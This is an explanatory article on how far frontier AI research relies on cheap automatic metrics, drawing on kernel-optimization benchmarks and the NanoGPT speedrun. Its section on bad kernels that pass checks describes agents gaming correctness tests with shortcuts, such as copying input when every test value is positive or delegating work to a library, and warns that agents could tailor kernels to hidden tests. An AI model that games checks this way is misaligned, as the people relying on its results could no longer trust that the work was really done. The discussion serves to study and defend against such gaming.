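# How much of frontier AI research and development is driven by cheap automatic metrics

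## What is a cheap automatic metric, and which parts of AI research might have one?

A cheap automatic metric is a number that tracks what a researcher wants and that a program, called the scorer, can compute quickly, at low cost and with little noise. Companies that build AI models run many experiments, and some produce a number like this, which shows almost immediately whether a change helped. For example, an engineer who rewrites code to make it faster can time it, and a researcher who changes how a small model learns can train it for a few minutes and measure how well it predicts text. AI agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools that let them write code, run experiments and act on the results, have become good at improving such numbers.

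People disagree about how much of AI research has cheap automatic metrics. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, attributes most progress to incremental work, and Jack Clark argued much the same a month earlier in *Automating AI Research*. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counters that improving a score is the easy part of research. Agents can do that by hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing something, measuring the score and keeping the changes that raise it. But the paper argues that hill-climbing cannot lead them to a good set of hypotheses, or to the realization that an approach has failed and it is time to start over. The two sides differ less about what agents can do today. Anthropic also reports a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals, and the agents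 that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering without help. The dispute is over how much AI progress depends on the work agents still do poorly, such as choosing goals and hypotheses and recognizing when an approach has failed.

### What a laboratory does to produce a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that training tunes until the network predicts text well. Frontier laboratories are the few companies that build the most capable models. Before a training run, their staff collect text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. Researchers also study the network's layout, called its architecture, and the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into small adjustments of the weights. Both kinds of research involve hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate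 (roughly, the size of each adjustment) that people choose before training and that training does not change.

Other staff work on kernels and infrastructure to make the hardware run fast. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. Infrastructure is the software and machinery that spread one training run over thousands of chips and restart it when some fail.

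Pretraining comes next. It is the long first phase of training, on large amounts of text, and can occupy a big cluster for weeks or months. Post-training covers the later phases that shape the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to programming problems. Evaluation means building and running tests, including benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Safety work includes looking for dangerous abilities and finding ways to supervise models whose output people can no longer easily check. Throughout, someone has to decide what to try next and what to drop.

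That list follows the life of a model. The research institute Epoch AI considered a similar arrangement for *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), its attempt to itemise the work, but rejected it, partly because tasks such as writing experiment code occur at every stage. It instead sorted more than sixty tasks by type of activity. Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. One area of research can involve several of these, so whether architecture research has a metric depends on the activity. Training a small model with a new architecture and reading off its error falls under Run, and a program can read off the error, while judging whether to use the idea in the next large model falls under Decide.

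Any such list probably also misses some work. The forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* describes "dark matter", the work that doesn't fit neatly into any category when one breaks a big research project into tasks.

### Four properties of a useful metric

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions that make a task easy for AI to learn: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check has little noise, and it ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* lists three: one can start a fresh attempt, make many attempts, and reward each automatically. Both are about training a model on a task. For a person or agent improving a piece of laboratory work, the conditions reduce to four properties of the metric.

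*Cost* is the computing and money that one measurement takes. *Delay* is the time between making a change and seeing the number. The two often rise together, but with more chips, researchers can run more measurements at once without getting any single result sooner.

*Noise* is the variation between measurements of the same thing. If you train the same small model twice from different random starting weights, the two results will differ a little. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher wants to detect an improvement of size δ by running the old and new versions n times each. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). For δ to be at least twice that, n must be at least 8σ²/δ². Detecting an improvement of size σ therefore takes 8 runs of each version, and detecting one half that size takes 32, so noise adds the most compute when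 the improvement is small.

*Fidelity* is how well the metric tracks the real goal. Wei treats it as part of noise, defining low noise as a tight correlation between the check and the quality of the solution. But the two need different remedies, because repeating a measurement averages out noise but doesn't help if the metric measures the wrong thing. Fidelity can also fall as scores rise. Clark notes that about 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, are wrong or ambiguous, so among the highest scores, a further gain may reflect the test's mistakes more than the model's skill.

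The quality of the signal seems to matter in practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves and ranked the signals they use, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. The gains the papers demonstrated followed that ranking. This pattern is what one would expect, but it comes from a very young literature and not from a controlled comparison.

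Any of the four properties can change. Wei points out that preparation can make checking much easier. An answer key makes a hard mathematics problem quick to check, and a thorough set of test cases does the same for code. A laboratory can thus make some of its work scorable by building a scorer first. Someone then has to judge whether the scorer is any good, and there may be no automatic way to do that.

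### The loop, and what a slow test does to it

With a metric in hand, hill-climbing goes like this:

1. Fix the goal, the scorer and the rules about what may change, and measure the starting version.
2. Propose a change and make it.
3. Run the new version and read the score.
4. If the score improved by more than the noise, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
5. Go back to step 2, starting from the best version so far.

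Anthropic runs a small version of this with each model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic had already done step 1 by setting the goal and the measure of success before Claude began.

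How far the loop gets depends heavily on how quickly it can run trials. In Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, and each trial trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The score is the model's validation loss (its average prediction error on text held out from training; lower is better), adjusted so that scores can be compared between models that split text into units differently. Five-minute trials allow 12 an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour night, though the actual number is slightly lower because each trial also takes time to start up. If renting the GPU costs $3 an hour, the night costs $24.

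Now suppose the only trustworthy test is a training run that costs $5 million and takes a month. The loop then runs 12 times a year instead of 12 times an hour, and the year's trials cost $60 million. Renting ten clusters would allow 120 trials a year, but researchers would still have to wait a month for each result before they could build on it.

Testing many changes quickly also makes it easier to mistake luck for progress. If all 100 overnight changes are worthless and their scores differ only by noise, the best will still look about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average, and a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep that change as an improvement. The remedy is to run the winners again, which leaves time to test fewer than 100 changes a night.

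Laboratories deal with the expensive case by using a proxy, a cheap measurement in place of a costly one, such as a small model's loss for a large model's quality. The five-minute test is a proxy too, since nobody's real goal is a model that has trained for five minutes. A proxy gives up some fidelity in exchange for lower cost and delay, and whether that is a good bargain varies from one kind of work to another. Nearly all laboratory work has some number that a program could compute:

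| Work | A number a program could compute | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Loss or benchmark score of a small model trained on the data | A small model may not benefit from the same data as a large one |
| Architecture and optimizer | Loss after a fixed amount of computing, or time to reach a fixed loss | Noise between runs; the gain may shrink at larger scale |
| Kernels | Running time, with a check on the output | The check covers only some inputs |
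| Infrastructure | Training speed; hours lost to failures | Some faults appear only on the full cluster |
| Large training run | Loss as the run proceeds | Very costly and slow; few or no repeat runs to compare with |
| Post-training | Benchmark scores; ratings from another model | Much of the behaviour that people want has no agreed right answer |
| Evaluation | Agreement with human graders | The product is itself a scorer, and human grading is slow |
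| Safety | Rate of bad behaviour on a fixed set of tests | The worst cases may be ones that nobody thought to test |
| Deciding what to try next | How well past choices turned out | Results come late, and only for the options somebody tried |

### A score does not supply the idea

Even if a program can score a piece of work, an agent may not be able to do that work by hill-climbing. Work is scorable if a program can grade the result well enough to tell which of two attempts is better. Hill-climbing is enough only if a series of changes, each an improvement on the last, leads to a good result in a reasonable number of trials.

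One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. This problem meets all five of his conditions, and problems like it have been tackled by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs and an automatic scorer selects among them. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets the five conditions within a few years. His forecast covers anything an AI might bring to a problem, including new ideas, so even if it is right, it wouldn't show that small adjustments are enough.

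Such metrics commonly fall short in two ways. First, the score may give no partial credit. A proof checker rejects a nearly finished proof just as it rejects a blank page, so its verdict doesn't show whether the early steps are progress. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems, which works well for training a model but does little for somebody who needs one particular proof. Second, the search may reach a local peak, where every small change lowers the score although a quite different design would raise it. Researchers could compare the transformer, the network architecture behind current language models, with its predecessors by training both and reading the scores, but somebody had to design it first. Clark and Anthropic both count it among the field's rare paradigm-shifting ideas.

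The line between search and ideas is blurry with agents. A language model proposing the next change can draw on thousands of papers and may rewrite the whole design at once, rather than just adjusting a setting. Determining whether a given gain came from search or from an idea requires looking at the changes that produced it.

An AI may still be able to do work that has no automatic score. Epoch AI's list includes writing a memo on the key takeaways of an experiment, which a model may do passably without a scorer. Karpathy accepts that skills without a checkable reward can emerge as a by-product of other training, but he would not count on it.

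Choosing a research direction raises both issues. Chen and colleagues split it into checking whether a direction succeeded and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better scorers help only with the checking.

### Three meanings of "share"

The claim that most of AI research is scorable could refer to researchers' hours, computing, or contribution to progress. The scorable share could be different for each, even within the same laboratory.

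Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Their accounts suggested that coding and debugging take up much of a project's time, while forming hypotheses and planning take little, though both kinds of work are essential. An automatic metric for all the coding would therefore cover most of the hours but miss work that every project needs. The sample is small, and the division of time has surely changed since then. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. As agents take over the coding, people spend a larger share of their remaining hours on judgment, so the share of human hours that can be scored automatically can fall even if the research itself stays the same.

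Measuring research by compute gives a different answer from measuring it by staff, since one large training run can occupy a huge cluster but few people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tracks how compute is allocated separately from the share of work that AI performs. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, about 6% of the company's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, and Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time but little compute. The same announcement put the share of research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%. That figure measures who does the work, so it would include work that no automatic scorer could grade.

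Most people care about contribution to progress, which is also the hardest thing to measure. If a gain required both a good idea and a good implementation, it makes little sense to credit 30% of it to one and 70% to the other. It makes more sense to ask how much faster progress would go if one kind of work sped up, but informed guesses differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety group, guesses that researchers working about 5 times faster would double the overall pace. It also quotes Anthropic's estimate that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift the company observes. The post interprets this as a speedup of around 40 times, which it considers far too high. Outsiders have little data to settle the question. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University policy centre,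 describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release.

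## Is kernel optimization decided by a scorer alone?

A program can grade a kernel almost completely once somebody has chosen the kernel, the inputs it has to handle and the accuracy it has to keep. AI agents have used such grades to beat expert engineers. The choices themselves are harder to grade. Agents have also written kernels that passed a carelessly designed check without doing the job properly, and speeding up one kernel a lot usually speeds up the whole model only a little.

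Kernels do well on all four properties of a metric. A trial is cheap and takes seconds, and repeated timings of the same code usually agree closely. Fidelity is high because engineers want the same answers sooner, and a trusted slow version can supply the right answer for any input. Clark, who thinks AI can already automate much of the engineering in AI development, warns that such easily verified rewards make kernel design unusually suitable for AI. Success with kernels is therefore weak evidence about work that is harder to grade.

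### Fusing two operations

Many kernels spend most of their time moving data. A GPU has to copy numbers from its large main memory into small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units before it can work on them.

Suppose a model has two lists of 100 million numbers, A and B. For each number in A, it has to apply the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and multiply the result by the matching number in B. This operation is called a gate because it controls how much of each number in B gets through.

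The plain version uses two kernels. The first reads A from main memory, computes the sigmoids and writes them back as a new list, S. The second reads S and B, multiplies them and writes the answer, C. Together they make five transfers to or from main memory: read A, write S, read S, read B, write C. At two bytes per number, each transfer moves 200 megabytes. A GPU that moves 2 terabytes a second needs 0.1 milliseconds per transfer, so the job takes about 0.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic adds almost no time, because the GPU does it while data is moving.

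A fused kernel reads A and B, computes each sigmoid, multiplies it while it is still on the chip, and writes C. The list S never goes to main memory, so three trips remain and the job takes 0.3 milliseconds, about 1.7 times faster. The GPU also starts one kernel instead of two.

A scorer grades the change by running both versions on the same lists, checking that the answers agree to within a small tolerance (a fused kernel may round slightly differently), and timing them. If the fused version passes and is faster, the agent keeps it without anyone having to judge the result, then tries something else, such as changing how many numbers each part of the chip handles at once.

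### Agents against expert engineers

GPU MODE, a community of kernel developers, held a contest to speed up TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3. TriMul combines one heavy matrix multiplication with many lighter steps, including gates like the one above. After the contest, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applied a method called TTT-Discover to TriMul. The method further trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on this one problem. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote 512 kernels. The scorer gave each kernel a reward that rose as its running time fell, or zero if it failed the correctness check or took too long. Training then shifted the model towards whatever had earned the highest rewards, and later attempts could start from a good earlier kernel. Training the model and generating the 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

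The running times below are in microseconds. As a control, the team had the original model write 25,600 kernels without training it or reusing earlier attempts.

| Chip | Best human entry | TTT-Discover | Speedup over best human | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,532 | 2,198 | 2.1× | 9,220 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 1.2× | 5,390 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 1.1× | 3,255 |
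| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 1.6× | 4,902 |

The scorer timed kernels only on the H100 during training, so the gains on the other chips came without tuning for them. The paper claims an improvement of more than 15% on every chip, but its B200 timings differ by only 12%. The control's best H100 kernel took almost four times as long as the best human entry, so the model needed the scores to get near the top.

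The GPU MODE organisers reviewed TTT-Discover's code and found its strategy similar to that of the best human entries: fusing the light steps, lowering the precision, and leaving the big multiplication to an existing library. TTT-Discover won by also fusing some of the more complex steps that most people had left separate.

Papers on other systems have since reported faster kernels. *K-Search* (2026) reports a time of 1,030 microseconds on the H100, which its developers measured on their own machines with the contest's evaluator. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a TriMul kernel that took 1,111 microseconds during the search but averaged 1,129 over three controlled reruns, so any luck in the first timing lowered it by less than 2%.

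In a second contest, for an operation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses to run its models, none of TTT-Discover's kernels was significantly faster than the best human entry. The contest used the MI300X chip, but the team couldn't rent many of them, so the scorer timed kernels on an NVIDIA chip instead. The substitution may explain the result, although the TriMul kernels had transferred well. Timings also varied a lot between rented MI300X machines, and a different kernel was fastest on each of the three the team tried.

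Google has put agent-written kernel code into production. Training its Gemini models involves multiplying matrices too large for a chip's fast memory, so a kernel cuts them into tiles and processes these one at a time. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the details of the chip, and engineers had written a rule to choose it. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used their system to improve that rule. Gemini models proposed changes to the rule's code, a scorer timed the kernel on Google's own chips, and a database stored good versions as material for later proposals. No proposal could make the answer wrong, because the multiplication itself didn't change. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel and held back half of them to test whether the new rule worked on shapes it wasn't tuned on.

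The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. According to the paper, the search took days, while engineers would have needed several months, but Google DeepMind (2025) put the engineers' time at weeks in its announcement. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 32% speedup on a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the transformer's attention step. A compiler had already heavily optimized the code it started from.

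Production use has grown since. Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips, and credits it with doubling the training speed of one of the largest transformer models at the payments company Klarna. Clark says Meta uses language models to write kernels for its own infrastructure. These are successes that companies chose to announce, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

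*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 36 tasks, each with a working but deliberately poor starting version, an expert's solution and an automatic scorer. Scores were low on the four tasks in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, and the gap between the best and worst models was widest there, at about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had trouble finding a promising change and making it work, but they rarely lost a good kernel once they had found one. Four tasks are a small sample, but the result fits the earlier point that kernel optimization also needs ideas, which a score does not provide.

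*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) drew its tasks from records of real work on a production cluster, weighted them by importance, and scored kernels against an estimate of the best speed the hardware allows. The best of six frontier coding agents scored 0.107, which the paper treats as far from deployable. The same team then built an agent that studies where a kernel spends its time before changing it, and its kernels outperformed some hand-tuned production kernels. The low first score was therefore partly due to how the models were set up.

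### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic's speed test for new models applies the same method to a whole training program that runs only on a CPU. Clark lists the average speedups that four models achieved. The last column shows how long a job that originally took 100 minutes would take after each speedup.

| Model | Date | Average speedup | Minutes left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× | 34.5 |
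| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 1.9 |

The human yardstick is a 4-times speedup, which would cut a 100-minute run to 25 minutes, but it assumes only four to eight hours of work. A skilled person with several weeks might do much better, so the test doesn't show that a 52-times speedup is impossible for humans.

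Anthropic cautions in a footnote that the multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that they are not real-world training speedups. Multiples also make late gains look large. Going from a 30-times speedup to a 52-times speedup saves only 1.4 more minutes on a job that originally took 100. But the series compares different models on the same task, and it shows agents improving quickly at this kind of work.

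Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at optimizing steps within a clearly defined experiment, but it evidently doesn't think the 52-fold speedup it reports carries over to research as a whole. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published about five months after the last result in the table, judges that model to be well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

### When a bad kernel passes the check

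These results are only as reliable as the correctness checks behind them. A check runs the kernel on some inputs, and a kernel can pass and still be wrong on other inputs. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so if every test input is positive, a kernel that just copies its input will pass. A search for the fastest passing kernel tends to find such shortcuts because skipping work saves time.

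*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tries to catch them with hidden tests that transform the inputs in four fixed ways, so a kernel that works only for one kind of input is more likely to fail. The paper also suggests having a language model read each kernel, spot assumptions such as "all inputs are positive", and write tests that break them. But the benchmark gives a model only one attempt at each kernel. The paper warns that if agents could revise a kernel after learning which hidden tests it had failed, they might adjust it to pass those tests without fixing the bug. Hidden tests are therefore awkward to combine with hill-climbing.

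A kernel can also give the right answers by calling someone else's code. When a benchmark requires kernels in a particular programming language, a model may write a few lines in that language and leave most of the work to an existing library. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* found that one model, Qwen3.7-Max, reached 84.8% correctness but only 43.8% adoption of the required language. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the purpose. A company that wants fast code should be happy with a kernel that calls a good library, as the TriMul kernels did for their large multiplication, but a test of kernel-writing skill has to exclude such kernels.

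*KernelGenBench* (2026) adds three layers of safeguards against such shortcuts and counts a kernel as correct only if it passes every test case. It also notes that its overall speedup is averaged over only the tasks a system solved, so a system that solves a few tasks very well can look faster than one that solves nearly all of them.

Google handled correctness differently in its two kernel projects. In the tile-size project, the system could change only the tile sizes, which cannot affect the answer. For FlashAttention, a program compared each proposed change with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which random tests alone could not have established.

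### What people decide before the timing starts

Somebody at Google had to choose to improve the matrix-multiplication kernel. A profiler, a program that records where running time goes, can help by listing the slowest kernels, and production records can show which tasks matter most. But a profile describes only the laboratory's current model. If the next model will use a different architecture, work on today's slowest kernel may be wasted, and engineers have to learn about that change from another source.

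People also have to decide which input shapes the scorer tests. The kernel in *Evolving in Thought Space* uses an NVIDIA library for the heavy multiplication when the shape is divisible by 128, and its own code for other shapes. If the scorer had tested only multiples of 128, the code for other shapes would not have affected the score. Google could collect its shapes from existing users of the kernel, but a new model may have no users yet.

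Precision is harder to settle. TTT-Discover's kernels store intermediate numbers in fp16, a 16-bit format that takes half the space of the common 32-bit one. The contest allowed this, and the kernels' outputs stayed within its error tolerance, but the organisers warned that it could make full workloads numerically unstable. Fp16 can hold numbers only up to 65,504, and anything much bigger becomes infinity. Small rounding errors can also build up when a model applies an operation many times. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore needs to know how much error the rest of the model can handle. Training a model with the new kernel could show this, but it may take days, while the existing test takes seconds.

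Running time also doesn't measure whether other engineers can understand and maintain the code. To improve the way Google's data centres assign jobs to machines, Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over a neural network trained for the task, partly because AlphaEvolve produced a short formula that engineers could read and debug. AlphaEvolve can also have a language model rate how simple a program is and add that rating to the score. This puts a number on maintainability, but the rating is harder to check than a running time.

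Setting all this up can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints that steered the system towards valid solutions. Kernel engineers usually have an easier start because the unoptimized kernel already defines the correct output.

### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

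If a kernel takes up a fraction p of a training run and becomes s times as fast, the run gets shorter by p(1 − 1/s). This is a form of Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. For AlphaEvolve's tile-size rule, s is 1.23, so 1 − 1/s is about 0.19. The run got 1% shorter, so p was about 0.01/0.19, or 5%. Making the same kernel 50 times as fast would have saved only about 5% of the run, because the other 95% would have taken as long as before.

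A 1% saving is still worth $1 million on a training run that costs $100 million, and later runs that use the same kernel also benefit. AlphaEvolve's job-assignment formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in all of Google's data centres. Small gains also add up, and if agents could make every part of a training run 23% faster, the run would take 19% less time. To do that, they would also have to speed up communication between chips and reduce the time lost to hardware failures, which faster kernels alone don't do.

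*FastKernels* (2026) measured how well speedups in single kernels carry over to whole models. It drew 384 tasks from 47 model architectures and ran five agents on them for a total of 6,900 agent-hours. It then put the agents' kernels back into the models the tasks came from. Kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times faster in isolation made the complete models at most 1.25 times faster. Amdahl's law can account for part of that drop, but many kernels also failed in the full models, and only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly without changes.

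When the benchmark tested kernels in isolation, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, matched or beat an agent named KDA at every level, but KDA scored three times higher on complete models. The isolated scores look like a nearly ideal metric, yet they were misleading about which agent was better, which is a serious failure of fidelity. A program can also time complete models, so this isn't an argument against scorers in general. A laboratory could have its agents optimize that time instead, but each trial would then require running a whole model.

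## Where did the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun come from?

Most of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from techniques already developed elsewhere, and only a small part came from deep new ideas. The speedrun is a public contest to train a model to a fixed loss in the least time on fixed hardware. It began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes, and contestants had cut that to 86 seconds by March 2026. They publish the code behind every record, so outsiders can see what people found when they had a cheap automatic metric. Contestants discovered Muon, an optimizer that developers have since used to train far larger models. AI agents have recently set records too, mostly by tuning settings and combining known methods.

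### The rules of the contest

Contestants train a language model on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs until its validation loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is 3.28 or lower. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 1 in 27. The first record was Karpathy's 45-minute run to reproduce the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million weights. Contestants can change the architecture, the optimizer and nearly everything else as long as they train on the same stream of text, whereas an engineer who speeds up a kernel has to keep its output the same.

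A trial takes only minutes, so the metric is cheap, but it is slightly noisy. According to the contest's README as it stood in February 2025, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, entrants should therefore do enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that their average loss meets the target. If the true average missed the target, results that good would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

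People still have to decide which speedups count. After record 21, the organisers banned a compiler setting that took about 3 seconds off the timed run by adding about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. They also left a 2.77-minute run off the list, which would have beaten the 2.99-minute record at the time, because its author had changed how the text splits into tokens.

### Most of the speedup came from borrowed ideas

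In April 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, classified 77 records by 36 contributors. Together these records made training 31 times faster. METR rated the depth of each idea on four levels:

- *Shallow* ideas use a library in an obvious way or change a setting.
- *Moderate* ideas adapt something in a way that takes expertise.
- *Deep* ideas are novel, or apply something from another field in a way that isn't obvious.
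- *Breakthroughs* are new research contributions that others have widely adopted.

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. METR also recorded whether contestants had imported an idea unchanged, adapted it substantially, or invented it during the contest. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times, and invented ideas 1.6 times.

It is tempting to read 21 out of 31 as 68%, but speedups multiply. Suppose one change cuts a run from 40 minutes to 20, and another then cuts it from 20 to 10. Each doubles the speed, so they deserve equal credit for the fourfold total, even though one saved 20 minutes and the other only 10. Logarithms give them equal credit, because log 4 = log 2 + log 2. Dividing the logarithm of each group's speedup by the logarithm of the total gives its share:

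| Group | Times faster | Natural log | Share of log speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow or moderate | 21 | 3.04 | 89% |
| Deep or breakthrough | 1.5 | 0.39 | 11% |
| Imported | 6.7 | 1.90 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 1.10 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 | 0.47 | 14% |

(The shares by origin add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Taken at face value, the table supports Anthropic and Clark's view that most progress is incremental. For example, record 7 came from upgrading a software library, and record 18 came from lowering one setting from 30 to 15.

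But many of the easy records relied on difficult work that other people had already done. In record 12, a contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for writing fast attention code. METR points out that the tool is sophisticated, although adopting it was straightforward. Early contestants also imported several architecture changes from published research. METR's labels describe only what each contestant added, so the 89% leaves out the deep research behind those imports.

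The shares also depend on the contest's starting point, a 2019 model. Contestants could import years of published improvements, and they used these up quickly. The first 20 records, set by mid-January 2025, account for 79% of the log speedup up to March 2026, and METR counts only one of them, Muon, as an invention. A third of the later records are inventions. Muon made training 1.26 times faster when introduced, so the later inventions must have contributed a factor of about 1.27, roughly a third of the log speedup since January 2025. A frontier laboratory presumably uses the best published techniques already, so the later period is probably the better guide to its work.

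The labels are rough. The METR researcher assigned them with help from Claude Code, and another reader might choose different ones. Some records combine several changes. Record 20, for instance, included a new attention pattern, a smaller constant in an optimizer and at least three other changes. An idea also has to spread widely to count as a breakthrough, and recent ideas have had little time to do so. The records include only what worked, so they don't show how many ideas people tried.

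Faster code seems to have mattered less than better learning. When the record stood at 3 minutes, the model needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the target, compared with 10 billion in Karpathy's run, so the amount of text fell 14-fold while the running time fell 15-fold. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 post, roughly estimates the seconds saved by each main change in that period. The machine-learning changes add up to 19 seconds and the engineering changes to 9. The number of arithmetic operations each record run needed also fell about as fast as the running time, according to estimates made by AI models for *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*.

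### Muon came from theory and trial together

At each training step, the optimizer's update to a weight matrix combines movements in many independent directions, a few of which are often much stronger than the rest. Muon makes them all about equally strong, so the weaker directions also affect what the model learns.

Calculating this exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales the adjustment so that no direction has a strength above 1, then applies a short formula to the whole matrix five times. Each time, a strength of x becomes 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The values never settle at exactly 1, but the developers found that anything between about 0.68 and 1.13 works well enough. Accepting that error let them choose coefficients that raise weak directions in few steps.

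Keller Jordan, who created the contest, introduced Muon with Jeremy Bernstein in record 3, in October 2024. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested this kind of repeated formula in a theoretical paper, as a way to compute an earlier optimizer called Shampoo, and their draft prompted Jordan's team to try it. The team settled many of the details by experiment in an older speedrun for image recognition. So METR is right to call Muon an invention, but it drew on outside theory, and much of it came from hill-climbing on a cheap metric. On whether an optimizer works, Jordan has written, "I only trust speedruns", as quoted by varunneal, who has written about the Muon refinements in later record runs.

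Muon first cut the speedrun time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, about 7% of the total log speedup. The record before it contributed more, about 10%, by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings, a published method for encoding each token's position. The 7% figure understates Muon's contribution to the speedrun because later records that refined it are counted separately. It also excludes Muon's value outside the contest. Muon has since been used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, although many other speedrun tricks may not carry over to models of that size. The contest measures time saved in training one small model, so a trick that works only on that model can score as well as a discovery that other developers can use.

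### What people pay for a 1% gain

In July 2026, METR estimated how much human work the contest's gains took. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent about 142 hours on six of their records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. Claude's estimates for those six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled all of Claude's estimates up by the same factor and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

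This figure covers the period since January 2025. It leaves out the work behind published papers that contestants drew on, and it relies heavily on two people's memories. METR found that the cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while the record time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This is surprising because one would expect gains to get harder to find, and METR doubts the pattern would hold over a wider range.

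Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The person who set record 58 tried roughly 30 ideas over about three days at Christmas, and the one that worked, a new attention mechanism called Paired Head Attention, made training 3.1% faster. Record 43, a gain of 1.3%, came from changing one line of code and took about five hours, mostly spent tuning. One contributor said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each contributor used only $3,000 to $4,000 of computing across all their records.

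This partly supports Kirgis and colleagues' argument that hill-climbing doesn't supply hypotheses. The speedrun has a nearly ideal metric, yet one of its best contestants was short of ideas to test. A person had to think of the 30 Christmas ideas, although the score was enough to choose among them.

METR also reports that invented changes took roughly eight times as many hours per 1% as imported ones. That comparison deserves little weight because it comes from the AI estimates, and METR told the model that inventions require more exploration. The contributors' own figures show no such gap. The three records that drew on published work took about 17 hours per 1% and the other three took about 13, though six records are far too few to settle the matter.

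### How far $10,000 takes an agent

METR used the human cost to define an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to beat people on small budgets because they find the easy gains quickly, then fall behind when those run out. METR calls this the apple-picking model. At a human cost of $2,500 per 1% improvement, an agent with a horizon of $2,500 would also improve the code by 1% for $2,500. With a larger budget, people would improve it more than the agent would.

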